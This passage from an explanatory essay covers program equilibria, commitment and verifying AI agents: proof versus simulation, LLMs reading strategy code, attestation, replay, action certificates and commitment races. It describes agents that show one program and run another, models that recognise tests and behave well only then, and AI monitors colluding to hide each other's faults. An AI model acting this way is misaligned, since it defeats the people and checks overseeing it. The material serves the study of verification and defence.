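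Some simple match-ups are still unsettled. One program in their collection cooperates with everyone except CupodBot, which it identifies by searching for a proof that the other program is CupodBot. Against DupocBot, this search fails, so the program cooperates. But to prove that the program will cooperate, DupocBot has to prove that a search as long as its own will fail. Whether such a proof fits within DupocBot's limit depends on an open question about how long certain proofs must be.

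### Choosing between proof and simulation

Simulation is less demanding for the checking agent, which only has to run the other program. Cooper and colleagues point out that proving anything about what a large neural network will do may be difficult or impossible, but an agent with a copy of the network can still run it. Oesterheld's program is also just a few lines long.

Searching for proofs can be extremely slow. As in the limited predictor problem, a program that tries every string in order has many times more work to do for each extra character in the proof. Duclaux and colleagues considered a full search impractical, so they worked out what the programs would do by reasoning about them instead of running them.

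Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem holds whatever the order of the search. If both programs start with the standard proof that two DupocBots cooperate, they finish in a fraction of a second. Finding a proof also doesn't take more computation as the agent becomes less willing to be exploited, whereas Oesterheld's program needs ten times as many simulations to cut a defector's gain to a tenth. But a ready-made proof works only for the programs it was written for, and programs that differ more need a more flexible search. In 2022, Critch and colleagues conjectured that two DupocBots with a smarter search could reach cooperation on an ordinary computer, and left it to others to build them.

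Programs that choose at random can also use proofs to check each other. In one version, each program cooperates with probability q once it has proved that the other will cooperate with at least that probability. They then both cooperate at least 2q − 1 of the time, or 90 per cent when q is 0.95.

Proof seems better for short programs with clearly written rules, because it gives certainty and lets nobody take advantage. For a neural network, simulation is more realistic. The players don't have to agree on a method, since programs that use proof and programs that use simulation cooperate with each other.

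### What no checking agent can decide

No method of checking works for every program. In 1936, Alan Turing showed that no program can always determine whether another will eventually stop, a question known as the halting problem. Suppose a checker could always do this. Somebody could then write a program that feeds its own code to the checker and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. It would loop forever if the checker predicted that it would stop, and stop if the checker predicted that it would run forever. The prediction would be wrong either way, so the checker cannot exist.

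The same difficulty affects cooperation. For any program X, we can write a new one that runs X and then cooperates. The new program cooperates only if X stops, so a checking agent that could always tell whether a program cooperates could also solve the halting problem. Rice's theorem extends this to every question about what programs do, rather than how they are written, unless the answer is the same for all programs.

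If a program has a time limit, an agent checking it can always find out what it will do by running it until the limit, but that may take too long. A search for short proofs can also miss true facts about very simple programs. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that looks for a proof, of at most k characters, that it will defect against itself. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. If such a proof existed, the program would find it and cooperate, which would make the proof's conclusion false. A reliable proof system therefore contains no such proof, so the program defects, but a search limited to proofs of at most k characters cannot establish that it will.

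A checking agent doesn't have to understand every program it might meet, so these results are less discouraging than they sound. It can deal only with programs it understands, and an agent that wants its trust can make itself understandable. Critch and colleagues note that DupocBot rewards programs whose cooperation is easy to verify and gives nothing to those with tangled code. A player who expects to meet DupocBot therefore has a reason to write a simple program. DupocBot will turn away some complicated programs that would have cooperated, just as Alice loses good business when she rejects assistants that think too slowly.

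### Language models that read and write the programs

Until recently, people wrote almost all the programs in this field by hand. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether large language models could read and write such programs. They first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. They repeated the test after deleting comments and disguising the names of the strategies, and again after scrambling every name in the code.

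| Model | Original code | Strategy names disguised | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B), reasoning step by step | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

The stronger models lost little accuracy when the names no longer gave any clues, so they must have followed at least some of the logic. All the models were less accurate on strategies that use random numbers. In the trust game, honesty paid better than theft only if Alice was right more than about 86 per cent of the time, and the best of these scores are close to that. The models are now more than a year old, and newer ones would probably do better. However, a dishonest Bobble would write its strategy to fool the reader, and nobody had done that with these strategies.

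Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the model Kimi K2 play against each other in matches of ten stages. At each stage, each copy wrote a program that could read its opponent's code, and the two programs played ten rounds of a game. Each copy could study its opponent's previous program before writing its next one. One game was the prisoner's dilemma. In the other, players collected coins on a grid. They earned 1 point for each coin of their own colour they took and lost 2 points for each one the other player took.

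One group of models was told only to maximise its score. A second was told to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third was allowed to use deception where it helped. The deceptive models tried to exploit their opponents most often but did not score much better than them. Every group scored best against the cooperative models but exploited them only moderately.

The programs read each other's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. The models kept adapting to their opponents, but did so by rewriting their programs between stages. In the prisoner's dilemma, they mostly settled on simple variants of tit for tat, which need only the record of earlier rounds. Cooperation can arise in a ten-round game without either program reading the other's code, so these matches are weak evidence of whether models could cooperate by checking each other in a single round.

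Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated what would happen if more successful types gradually replaced less successful ones. In the coin game, the pure score-maximisers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population could settle on either the cooperative type or the deceptive one, depending on its starting mix of types.

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave o4-mini one player's code and asked it to write the best reply. The model then improved its program using error messages and the results of play. In three simple games where both players always receive the same payoff, the programs quickly found the best outcome, even when each player could lose 30 from a mismatch. In a harder task, where two players had to meet on a grid to collect food, results were unstable and got worse in the later steps. All these games tested coordination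 rather than trust, because neither player could gain by cheating.

Lin and colleagues cite Rice's theorem as a reason to have a language model estimate what a program will do instead of proving it. But models can also help with proofs. In about two months, Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean behind Duclaux and colleagues' results. Nobody has to trust the models, because Lean checks each proof.

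## Whether the agent that was checked is the one that acts

DupocBot cooperates once it has proved that the code it is given will cooperate, and Alice's programmer runs whatever code Bobble sends. Both checks depend on the same code acting later. If Bobble sends Alice an honest program but runs a different one, she can't learn what will happen to her savings even from a perfect simulation of the program she received.

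### How a checked agent can still cheat

The simplest way to cheat is to show one program and run another. Many companies sell access to language models that other companies built. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), such a seller can advertise an expensive model, serve a cheaper or more heavily compressed one and keep the difference. An ordinary exchange doesn't prove which model wrote the answer. The paper proposes asking the service an everyday question many times and comparing its one-token answers (a token is a word or part of one) with those of the advertised model. A seller could hardly fake the pattern of answers without imitating the whole model. But if Bobble runs the right model with one small change, so that it steals only from accounts holding more than $90,000, the test would probably miss it, because the answers to everyday questions would look the same.

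Bobble could also show Alice the real code and change it afterwards. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) describes an agent with a certificate for writing and testing code that later picks up a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Under existing schemes its certificate remains valid, although the agent can now do much more. Someone could also replace one of its tools with different code under the same name and version number. Zhou proposes putting a hash of the agent's full set of tools in its certificate and comparing it with a fresh hash whenever the agent asks for access. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes it. For a closed-source tool, though, the hash covers only the public description, so the owner can still change what the tool does without changing the hash.

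An agent whose code never changes may behave well in a simulation because it recognises that it is in one. For example, Bobble's assistant might cooperate when the bank account is one that testers use and steal otherwise. A programmer would spot that rule in ordinary code, but might never find it among the billions of numbers in a neural network.

Even if Alice has proof that the honest assistant is running, she may still lose her savings to a second program that has the same bank password. Proving that a machine is running some program is much easier than proving that it is running nothing else. If Alice knew exactly how much computing power Bobble had, she could ask it to use whatever the assistant didn't need for calculations that are slow to do but quick to check. That would leave nothing for a second program, unless Bobble had found a faster way to do the calculations or owned a machine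 she didn't know about. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a proposal for monitoring AI computing between rival states, lists safeguards against hidden workloads among its requirements.

### Changes that the other side cannot see

Each of these gaps lets an agent change what it does without changing what the other side sees. Duclaux and colleagues proved what follows when that is always possible. A player has undetectable deviations if, for any program it might submit, any information that program might receive about the other player, and any action, there is a second program that the other player cannot tell apart from the first and that takes that action when it receives that information.

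Their theorem concerns pure equilibria, in which neither player chooses at random. If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of the pure equilibria between programs are exactly the pure equilibria of the original game. The proof is short:

1. Suppose two programs, one from each player, form a pure equilibrium. Find the first player's best reply, in the original game, to the action that the second program takes.
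2. The first player could submit a program that takes this best reply and looks exactly like its current one.
3. The second program would receive the same information as before, so it would take the same action as before.
4. The switch would therefore earn the first player whatever the best reply earns in the original game. In an equilibrium no switch can raise a player's payoff, so the first player's current action must already be a best reply.
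5. The same goes for the second player. The two actions are best replies to each other, which makes them an equilibrium of the original game.
6. Conversely, start from any pure equilibrium of the original game, and let each player submit a program that always takes its part in it. Neither player can gain by switching, because the other's program ignores whatever it sees.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the only pure equilibrium is mutual defection, so the players gain nothing by submitting programs. The first four steps also work when only one player has undetectable deviations. If Bobble can secretly alter its assistant, then in any pure equilibrium the assistant must play Bobble's best reply to what Alice does. If Alice trusts it, the best reply is to steal, so she walks out, as she did before anyone could read code.

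Undetectable deviations disappear if each player sees the other's exact code, because no two different programs then look the same. Duclaux and colleagues also studied intermediate cases, where a program receives only probabilities for which program it faces. They used eight programs for the prisoner's dilemma and measured transparency as the share of a program's uncertainty about the other that this information removes. A cautious program cooperates only if it is likely enough to be facing a program it would cooperate with.

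When the programs required a probability of at least 80 per cent and the information was about behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required only 50 per cent could cooperate at a transparency of 0.14, while programs that required certainty needed full transparency. But a version of DupocBot that acts on probabilities can be exploited, unlike DupocBot itself, if the information makes a cheat look like a cooperator.

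### Tests that an agent can recognise

Black-box testing means watching what a program does on chosen inputs without reading its code. As Duclaux and colleagues note, a player who faces only such tests can deviate on every other input without being detected. Testing can therefore deter an opportunist only if the opportunist cannot tell test inputs from real ones. The Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models* warns that a company could design a model to do well in safety tests and behave differently in use, and that an auditor would not see this because the model's weights are opaque.

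Testing becomes harder even if the assistant recognises only some of the tests. Alice needed only five clean test runs to keep Bobble honest when its assistant could not recognise a test. Suppose instead that the assistant recognises a share t of the tests and never mistakes real use for a test. It can cooperate in every test it recognises and steal occasionally in the situations it can't classify. Only the unrecognised tests can catch it, so Alice needs 5/(1 − t) tests in total. She needs 10 if the assistant recognises half of them, 50 if it recognises 90 per cent and 500 if it recognises 99 per cent, and no number is enough if it recognises them all.

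Language models sometimes recognise tests. The system card for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, reports that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated.

Kovařík and colleagues assumed that a simulation looks identical to reality, so the difficulty cannot arise in the nested simulations they described. Someone testing a real assistant would have to make the test look real, with convincing customers, bank accounts and sums of money. The remedies that follow mostly avoid the need for a realistic test by controlling which program runs or by checking what it does in real use.

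### Building the agent together

Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, suggested that two AI systems meeting for the first time could prove their code to each other by each rebuilding itself from scratch while the other watched. They could also agree on a joint successor, watch each other build it, hand over everything they own to it and shut down. Both methods would need a technology that Dai called "secure joint construction".

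Asked for a precise model, Dai assumed a service that takes a program's text from each player and builds one machine for each different text. Each player then decides whether to transfer its resources to its machine, which makes that player's moves from then on. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if both submitted it and transferred their resources, and defects otherwise. If both then transfer their resources, each gets 2 under the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier. A player who submits another text, or keeps its resources, faces a machine that defects, and gets at most 1. The program is much like the one that cooperates only with an exact copy, but here the service guarantees that the text each player submits is what runs.

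The model assumes that two distrustful parties can build such a service, which is the hardest part. Each would have to trust its own ability to notice tampering and would need an accurate list of what the other owns. One party might build a second agent in secret or only pretend to shut down. Critics concluded that the idea restates the original problem. A defender replied that the joint successor would outcompete the originals, but that holds only if the originals really have given up most of their resources.

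Alice needs less than this. Her programmer and Bobble's engineers could install the assistant on a new machine together, and she could give only that machine access to her account. Bobble could keep everything else it owns, even dishonest programs, as long as none of it could reach her money.

### Attested hardware

Some processors can do part of this monitoring. They run a program in a trusted execution environment, an area encrypted with keys that the rest of the machine never holds. In a process called remote attestation, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software when the program starts and signs it with a signature that traces back to the manufacturer. Alice could compare the signed fingerprint with the fingerprint of the code her programmer read, and keep her money if they differed. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes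 a system that extends this protection to graphics processors, which run most large AI models.

The protection slows models only slightly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that encrypting the link between the main processor and the graphics processor slows a Llama model with 8 billion parameters by less than 7 per cent, and one with 70 billion hardly at all. *EnclaveX* (2026) tested a further layer of attestation on an 8-billion-parameter model and found no slowdown beyond that of the protected machine it ran on.

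Alice would still have to trust the companies that designed and made the chip, as *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI, points out. She would also have to trust anyone with physical access to it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that these environments defend against hostile software but are not secure by design against physical attack, and that recent versions have given up physical protection for speed. That is a serious weakness if Bobble, the party she is worried about, keeps the machine in its own building. A machine at another company's site would suit her better.

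The fingerprint also describes the software only as it was at launch. The assistant could acquire new tools an hour later, so the launched program must be written to block them. The fingerprint also doesn't show what the program will do with her money, so her programmer still has to determine that.

AI companies may extend the idea to individual answers. The AViD page quotes Anthropic's public commitment to develop a prototype of "provable inference", which would sign a model's outputs so that others could attribute them to a particular set of weights.

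### Replaying what the agent did

Alice could instead record the assistant's inputs and outputs as it acts, and later have someone run the same inputs through the agreed program. If the outputs differ, either another program acted or someone altered the record. The assistant cannot behave well only for the replay, because its real action is already recorded when Alice decides what to check.

Language models make this harder, because the same model can answer the same question differently. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that this happens even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove random choice. Rounding makes a computer's sums depend slightly on the order of the additions, and that order can depend on how many requests the provider handles at once. A model that runs alone on a local machine with a fixed random seed does repeat its answers exactly.

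Several methods allow for the small differences. *DiFR* (2025) fixes the random seed in advance, so nearly all of an honest provider's tokens should match those from a trusted replay. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider commits to a particular model at the start. For each query an auditor selects, the provider then proves how far its calculations differed from that model's, without having to reproduce them exactly.

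Models vary greatly in how closely they reproduce their own outputs when replayed. Zhou compared nine models from seven providers and scored how closely repeated outputs matched, character by character. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.987 and Kimi K2.5 scored 0.169. Outputs from different providers' models scored about 0.11 on average, so replaying could hardly distinguish Kimi K2.5 from a substitute from another provider.

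Zhou also calculated how often an agent might still fail after a run of successful replays. If n randomly chosen replays all match, then with 99 per cent confidence the agent would fail on at most a share 1 − 0.01^(1/n) of such inputs. This limit is 37 per cent after ten matches, just under 9 per cent after 50, and just under 1 per cent after 500. Even the last figure should not reassure Alice much, since an assistant with 1,000 customers could still steal from nine of them.

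A replay also comes too late to save her money, so it needs a penalty to deter theft. Suppose someone replays a randomly chosen tenth of the assistant's dealings, and Bobble forfeits a bond whenever a replay exposes a theft. The expected loss from stealing is a tenth of the bond, so the bond must exceed $1.25 million to outweigh the extra $125,000 that theft earns. If the model's replays are unreliable, an honest firm would sometimes lose this bond too.

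Anyone who replays an agent's run must trust the record of its inputs. In Zhou's design, the sender signs each input so that the agent receiving it cannot rewrite it. But if one agent in a chain cannot be replayed, the checks on all later agents show only that they correctly processed whatever it passed on.

A cryptographic proof of the model's entire calculation would make the replay unnecessary, but Zhou puts the time to produce one at about 120 seconds per interaction. Checking one of Zhou's basic certificates takes 97 millionths of a second.

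### Certificates for single actions

Attestation and replay are both meant to establish which program acted. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes checking the action instead. The agent attaches a short cryptographic proof to each proposed action, showing that the action satisfies an agreed policy. The receiving system rejects any action without a valid proof, so it doesn't matter which program produced the proof.

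A compiler makes such proofs possible by turning the policy into a polynomial that is zero when the policy is satisfied and positive when it is not. The statement "x equals y" becomes (x − y)², which is zero only if they are equal. "And" becomes addition, because a sum of terms that are never negative is zero only if every term is. "Or" becomes multiplication, because a product is zero if either factor is.

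Suppose the policy is that the assistant must pay $125,000 into either account 1 or account 2, both of which belong to Alice. Let a be the amount in thousands and d the number of the account. The polynomial is

(a − 125)² + (d − 1)²(d − 2)².

Paying 125 into account 2 gives zero, but paying it into account 9 gives 64 × 49 = 3,136, so the assistant could not produce a valid certificate for the second payment. Alice could do this arithmetic herself. A certificate is more useful when the policy involves a long calculation that she would otherwise have to repeat, or private data that some versions of the proof keep hidden from her.

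Gabbay states that a certificate does not show that the policy was the right one, that the compiler translated it correctly, or that the cryptographic settings were well chosen. Gabbay has not yet measured the resources needed to produce the proofs.

### Contracts that make prediction unnecessary

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, apply a check of this kind to everything an agent does. The agent runs inside the Airlock, a sandbox that holds the money and documents the contract covers. It can affect the outside world only through the tools the contract lists. Before each use of a tool, the agent must supply a proof that the contract's terms will hold throughout the operation, however outside services respond. The Airlock itself determines what must be proved, and it runs the tool only if the proof is correct.

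In their example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, book only hotels with a rating of at least 7 out of 10, and send the family's passport only to the consulate. An AI model that both sides chose beforehand rates the hotels. The Airlock also holds a fee of €300, which goes to the agency when the trip is booked and the visa granted, or back to the family if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass. A sample session runs like this:

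| What the agent tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Book a hotel that pays the agency commission | Rejected: the hotel has no rating yet |
| Have that hotel rated, then ask for a better rating | 5 both times: the first rating stays on record |
| Book another hotel, rated 8, for €900 | Booked |
| Send the passport to an address given in an email | Rejected: the address is not the consulate's |
| Collect the fee while the visa is pending | Rejected: the job is unfinished |
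| Collect the fee once the consulate has granted the visa | The agency receives €300 |

The session illustrates the design and is not an experiment. But Ciliberto and colleagues proved, and checked in Lean, that under their assumptions the terms hold at every moment for every agent, including a malicious one. The family therefore does not need to predict the agent or know which program it is. A similar contract could allow Alice's assistant to invest her savings only with named banks and pay the proceeds only to her. The assistant might still invest badly, but it could not take the money.

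She would also be relying on the proof checker to accept only true statements, and on the descriptions of the tools to cover everything the tools can do. The Airlock must be running the software that both sides agreed on. They confirm this by remote attestation, so the weaknesses of attested hardware apply here too. The agent must also have no way to act except through the approved tools. If it could reach a mailbox directly, for instance, it could delete messages while an approved tool was reading them.

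A contract's terms may be wrong. It might require a flight and a hotel but not that their dates match, so every step could pass its check even though the trip was useless. A hotel could also word its description to win a good rating from the AI model.

Ciliberto and colleagues have not yet measured how practical this is, including how often agents would find the proofs in time. The outlook improved in 2026, when machine-written proofs about software became much cheaper. In October, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4, had taken 20 person-years. Kleppmann (2025) had argued in *Prediction* that language models suit this work because the checker rejects any invalid proof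 and the model tries again. Alice could therefore let Bobble's assistant write its own proofs.

### How much to disclose

Most of these remedies require the committing agent to reveal something, and it may have good reasons not to. Bobble's code may contain trade secrets, and its records may hold other customers' data. A hostile reader could also look for weaknesses, as in the password game, where anyone who could simulate the partner could rob him.

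*All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, which discusses how states could verify treaties on AI, warns that the checking equipment must not give attackers new ways in. It names the transfer of confidential information into a secure checking facility as a key difficulty. The design in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* does not let confidential data leave the monitored site, even in encrypted form, and releases only what both sides agreed on beforehand.

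Cryptography can also limit what an agent reveals. One version of Zhou's certificates lets an agent prove that it uses an approved model without showing which tools it has. Checking such a certificate takes 13.8 milliseconds, about 142 times as long as checking a basic one but still too short for a person to notice. Ciliberto and colleagues' Airlock hides the passport's contents from the agent. But if the agent runs on another company's model, that company receives everything the agent sees, so the family must also decide whether to trust that company.

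Openness between two agents can harm people outside the deal. Duclaux and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI agents that are used to check each other, where "cooperation" would mean covering up each other's faults. There, the transparency that lets agents trust each other is a danger, and the people in charge may want to limit it. Ciliberto and colleagues add that enforceable contracts could support harmful coordination or make threats more credible, and they suggest requiring extra approval for some contracts.

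The theorem on undetectable deviations means that Bobble can keep secret only what cannot change what happens to Alice's money. It can hide its investment strategy if the code that pays her doesn't depend on it. To hide the payment code, Bobble must prove what that code does, and it still has to show that no other program can move the money.

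## Moving first when the other side cannot see or will not look

Even a sound proof of what Bobble's payment code does helps Bobble only if Alice reads it and acts on it. In the Stackelberg game, she saw Bobble's instructions perfectly and at no cost. Committing first may be worth much less if her view is slightly imperfect or she would rather not look.

### A follower who is too sure

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, separated two assumptions that economists usually make together: that one player moves first, and that the next player sees the move perfectly. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's own example. One way to read it is as a market in which a leading firm chooses high or normal output and a following firm chooses low or normal output. The leader's payoff comes first:

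| | Follower: low output | Follower: normal output |
|---|---|---|
| Leader: high output | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader: normal output | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the firms choose at the same time, the leader picks normal output, which earns it 1 more than high output whatever the follower does. The follower then does best with normal output too, and each gets 4. If the leader can commit to high output where the follower can see it, the follower's best reply is low output, so the leader gets 5 and the follower 2.

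Now suppose the follower receives a report of the leader's output that is wrong one time in 100.

1. Suppose there is an equilibrium in which the leader is certain to choose high output. The follower expects this, so if the report says "normal", the follower concludes that the report is wrong.
2. The follower therefore chooses low output whatever the report says.
3. The leader can now switch to normal output without changing the follower's reply, and get 6 instead of 5. So this was not an equilibrium after all.
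4. If the leader is certain to choose normal output, the follower again ignores the report and chooses normal output. The leader would lose 1 by switching, so this is an equilibrium.

In the only pure equilibrium, both firms behave as if nobody had moved first, however rare the errors are. Duclaux and colleagues' theorem gives the same result for deviations that the other side cannot detect. Here the follower does get evidence of a deviation, but is too sure of the leader's move to believe it.

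### Why a little doubt restores the advantage

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on leaving out strategies that use chance. Suppose the leader chooses high output 99 per cent of the time. A report of "normal" is then as likely to be true as false, so the follower has a reason to take it seriously. In equilibrium, the follower always answers "high" with low output, and answers "normal" with low output 49 per cent of the time. The leader expects 4.99 from either choice, almost the full 5. The leader deviates less often as errors become rarer, just as Bobble stole less often when simulation became cheaper.

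Turocy finds that this equilibrium exists as long as the report is right at least three-quarters of the time. In a third equilibrium, the leader chooses high output only 1 per cent of the time and gains almost nothing from moving first. Van Damme and Hurkens's proposed theory for choosing among the three selects the one closest to full commitment. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) finds that in almost all games with several leaders and followers, at least one outcome of the game without errors remains nearly unchanged when errors are rare.

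The same reasoning works for Alice. Suppose her programmer judges the assistant correctly 99 times in 100. In the corresponding equilibrium, Bobble submits a thieving assistant about one time in 400, and Alice trusts about 16 per cent of the assistants that get a bad report. She expects about 24.7 and Bobble about 24.8, compared with 25 each under perfect observation. The programmer has to be right more than six-sevenths of the time, the same accuracy Alice needed for honesty to do better than theft.

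The leader's deviations can also be accidental. If leading firms choose normal output by mistake 2 per cent of the time, a report of "normal" is right about two times in three, and the follower should believe it. Bagwell's argument holds only if the follower is completely certain what the leader will do, which must be rare.

If looking reduces the follower's payoff, this can undermine commitment as much as an unreliable report does, because a follower who is sure of the leader's move will not look. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, including the usual one where firms choose quantities, even a small reduction leaves both sides with the payoffs they would get if the follower could not see the leader's move. In Bagwell's two-by-two game, however, commitment can keep its value. If looking reduces the follower's payoff by 0.05, there is an equilibrium in which the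 leader chooses normal output 5 per cent of the time, and the follower looks half the time and otherwise chooses low output. The leader still gets 5. *The Fragility of Commitment* also finds that commitment regains its value if the players are less than fully rational.

### What players did with unreliable reports

*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) tested Bagwell's prediction on students at Humboldt University in Berlin. The students played a game much like Bagwell's, with a new partner in each round. In the versions with errors, a numbered chip drawn from an urn determined whether the follower received a true or a false report.

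| Accuracy of the report | Leaders choosing high output in the first round | In the last round |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (5 rounds) | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 99% (5 rounds) | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 90% (5 rounds) | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 90% (10 rounds) | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Leaders were cautious at first when errors were common, but they learned to commit. Followers mostly treated the report as fact. In the games with errors, they answered a report of "high" with normal output in only 16 of 212 cases. In the last rounds, the leaders' choices fit van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium, but too few followers received a report of "normal" to test its prediction for followers. Oddly, the leaders whose moves were perfectly visible used their advantage less by the end than those facing 1 per cent errors, which Huck and Müller suspect was because they got bored.

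### Refusing to look

In Bagwell's game, the follower gets 2 instead of 4 when it can see the leader's move. The conflict is sharper in the game of chicken. Here are the payoffs from *Boomerang*, a proposed protocol for making commitments, with the drivers renamed Mira and Jonas. A driver who swerves hits a shrubbery, which ruins the car's paint.

| | Jonas swerves | Jonas goes straight |
|---|---|---|
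| Mira swerves | −20, −20 | −20, 10 |
| Mira goes straight | 10, −20 | −100, −100 |

If Mira throws her steering wheel out of the window and Jonas sees it, he can only choose between swerving for −20 and going straight for −100, so he swerves and she gets 10. If he had visibly put on a blindfold first, throwing away the wheel would not have influenced him. She would have to guess what he would do, and should go straight only if she thought the chance of him going straight was below about 27 per cent.

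The blindfold stops Mira from influencing Jonas, but it doesn't help him influence her. He could also adopt a policy of going straight whatever she does. If she learns of it in time, she will swerve. But that policy is a commitment too, and if she has already thrown away her steering wheel, they crash.

Poulsen (2007), in *Learning to Make Strategic Moves*, tested whether people see the point of a blindfold. Pairs of players in Copenhagen had 100 points to divide. The first player demanded a share, then the second did, and both got nothing if the demands added up to more than 100. A second player who sees the first demand can only take what is left or wreck the deal, so the first player can ask for nearly everything. In one version, the second player could refuse in advance to see the demand, and the first player would know. In another, the first player would not know. The second player's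 average earnings were:

| | Second player looks | Second player refuses to look |
|---|---|---|
| First player knows which | 31.2 | 46.3 |
| First player does not know | 33.7 | 21.4 |

When the first player knew that the second had refused to look, both usually asked for exactly half. The first player earned about 46 either way, because high demands often provoked the second player into wrecking the deal. When the refusal was secret, the first player asked for about 60, and a second player who asked for half usually got nothing.

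People learned this slowly. More than 60 per cent looked in the first of the 15 rounds of the open version, and fewer than 15 per cent did by the end. Poulsen thinks they were used to treating information as good, which is sensible in most of life. Free simulation harmed the simulator in the commitment game, so she too needed a way to show that she would not look.

### Threats that anyone can verify

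A method that makes promises checkable also makes threats checkable. Suppose Bobble holds Alice's private records. Publishing them would cost Alice $50,000 and Bobble $1,000 in legal fees. If Bobble demands $20,000 to keep them secret, Alice can refuse, because Bobble would gain nothing by publishing them after she refused. But if Bobble hands the records to a program that will publish them unless she pays, and proves to her what the program does, her best option is to pay.

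Alice could protect herself by visibly committing beforehand never to pay. Installing the program would then only cost Bobble money. If each commits before learning of the other's commitment, the program publishes the records and both lose.

Alice might try to respond to promises and ignore threats. That is easy enough here, because Bobble would not want to publish the records if it had no hope of payment. It is harder in a negotiation over price, where a firm that refuses to sell below $100 may be making a threat or may have high costs, and Alice may not be able to tell which.

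### Racing to commit

In a commitment race, each agent gains by committing before it learns what the other has committed to. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how consequentialists can fall into one. Consequentialists here are agents that choose purely by expected consequences, regardless of whether past bad behaviour created the choice they face. They are bullies, because they will threaten anyone likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats themselves.

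The race to commit takes place in logical time, so an agent is first if it commits before working out what the other agent has committed to. Two agents can therefore both be first, even if one commits years after the other, as long as neither knew or had predicted the other's commitment when it made its own.

The argument that this leads to disaster has four steps:

1. An agent that learns of a commitment gives way to it.
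2. Each agent therefore gains by committing before it learns about the others.
3. Committing early means committing after little thought.
4. Commitments made after little thought, in ignorance of each other, will sometimes be incompatible, and neither agent can then back down.

Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each decide, early on, to punish anyone who bullies them. One thinks it is bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. Suppose they have 100 units of energy to share, and one of them can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives about 33 to the system with the limit and about 67 to the other. If each favours the rule that gives it more, their demands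 add up to about 117, and each regards the other as a bully.

### How strong the argument is

The first step does not hold for everyone. In Poulsen's experiment, when the second player openly chose to look, about a quarter of encounters ended with no deal, and refusals became more common as the demands rose. Committing early is a poor choice against people like that. In the game of chicken above, throwing away the wheel is worse than swerving if more than 27 per cent of opponents will go straight regardless. Kokotajlo accepts that concern for reputation usually protects people when the stakes are low, since a child who gives up lunch money once will lose it again.

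The second step depends on the commitment being visible and hard to undo. Human threats often lack both qualities. Kokotajlo expects AI systems to be more dangerous here, since they could bind themselves by changing their own code, and others could read the result. Reputation might also restrain them less, and victims might find it harder to retaliate. These are reasons to worry about some future systems, but a system whose owner can quietly replace its code has little to gain from racing to commit first.

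The third step is only partly right. An agent has no reason to hurry thinking that doesn't involve its rivals, such as checking its own arithmetic. But the thinking it most needs to do before bargaining, about what others want and would consider fair, is also the most likely to reveal what they have committed to. *Commitment Robust Equilibria and Endogenous Timing* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1993) models a simpler form of this choice, in which each player can move early and force the other to respond, or move late and respond to the other. Moving late has some value in such games, which limits how hard anyone should race to move first.

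How bad the fourth step is depends on what the commitments require when they clash. Two drivers who have thrown away their steering wheels will crash, while two bargainers who have committed to demanding slightly too much may lose only a little. Kokotajlo is not certain the problem is big, and presents the argument as a reason to think harder before building systems that can bind themselves.

### Fixing a policy before learning anything

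An updateless agent seems well protected, because it can safely read any threat if it has already chosen a policy of never giving in. In the blackmail example, an updateless Alice would not need the blindfold.

But the agent has to choose that policy using its early beliefs, and these can lead it into a crash. Suppose Mira and Jonas each think there is a 20 per cent chance that the other will go straight regardless, and an 80 per cent chance that the other will respond to what they see. A policy of always going straight is then worth 0.2 × −100 + 0.8 × 10 = −12, while a policy of always giving way is worth −20. If those are the only two policies they consider, both choose to go straight. Each then learns that the other has made the same choice, but goes straight anyway because that was the policy. Drivers who responded to what they learned could have avoided the crash.

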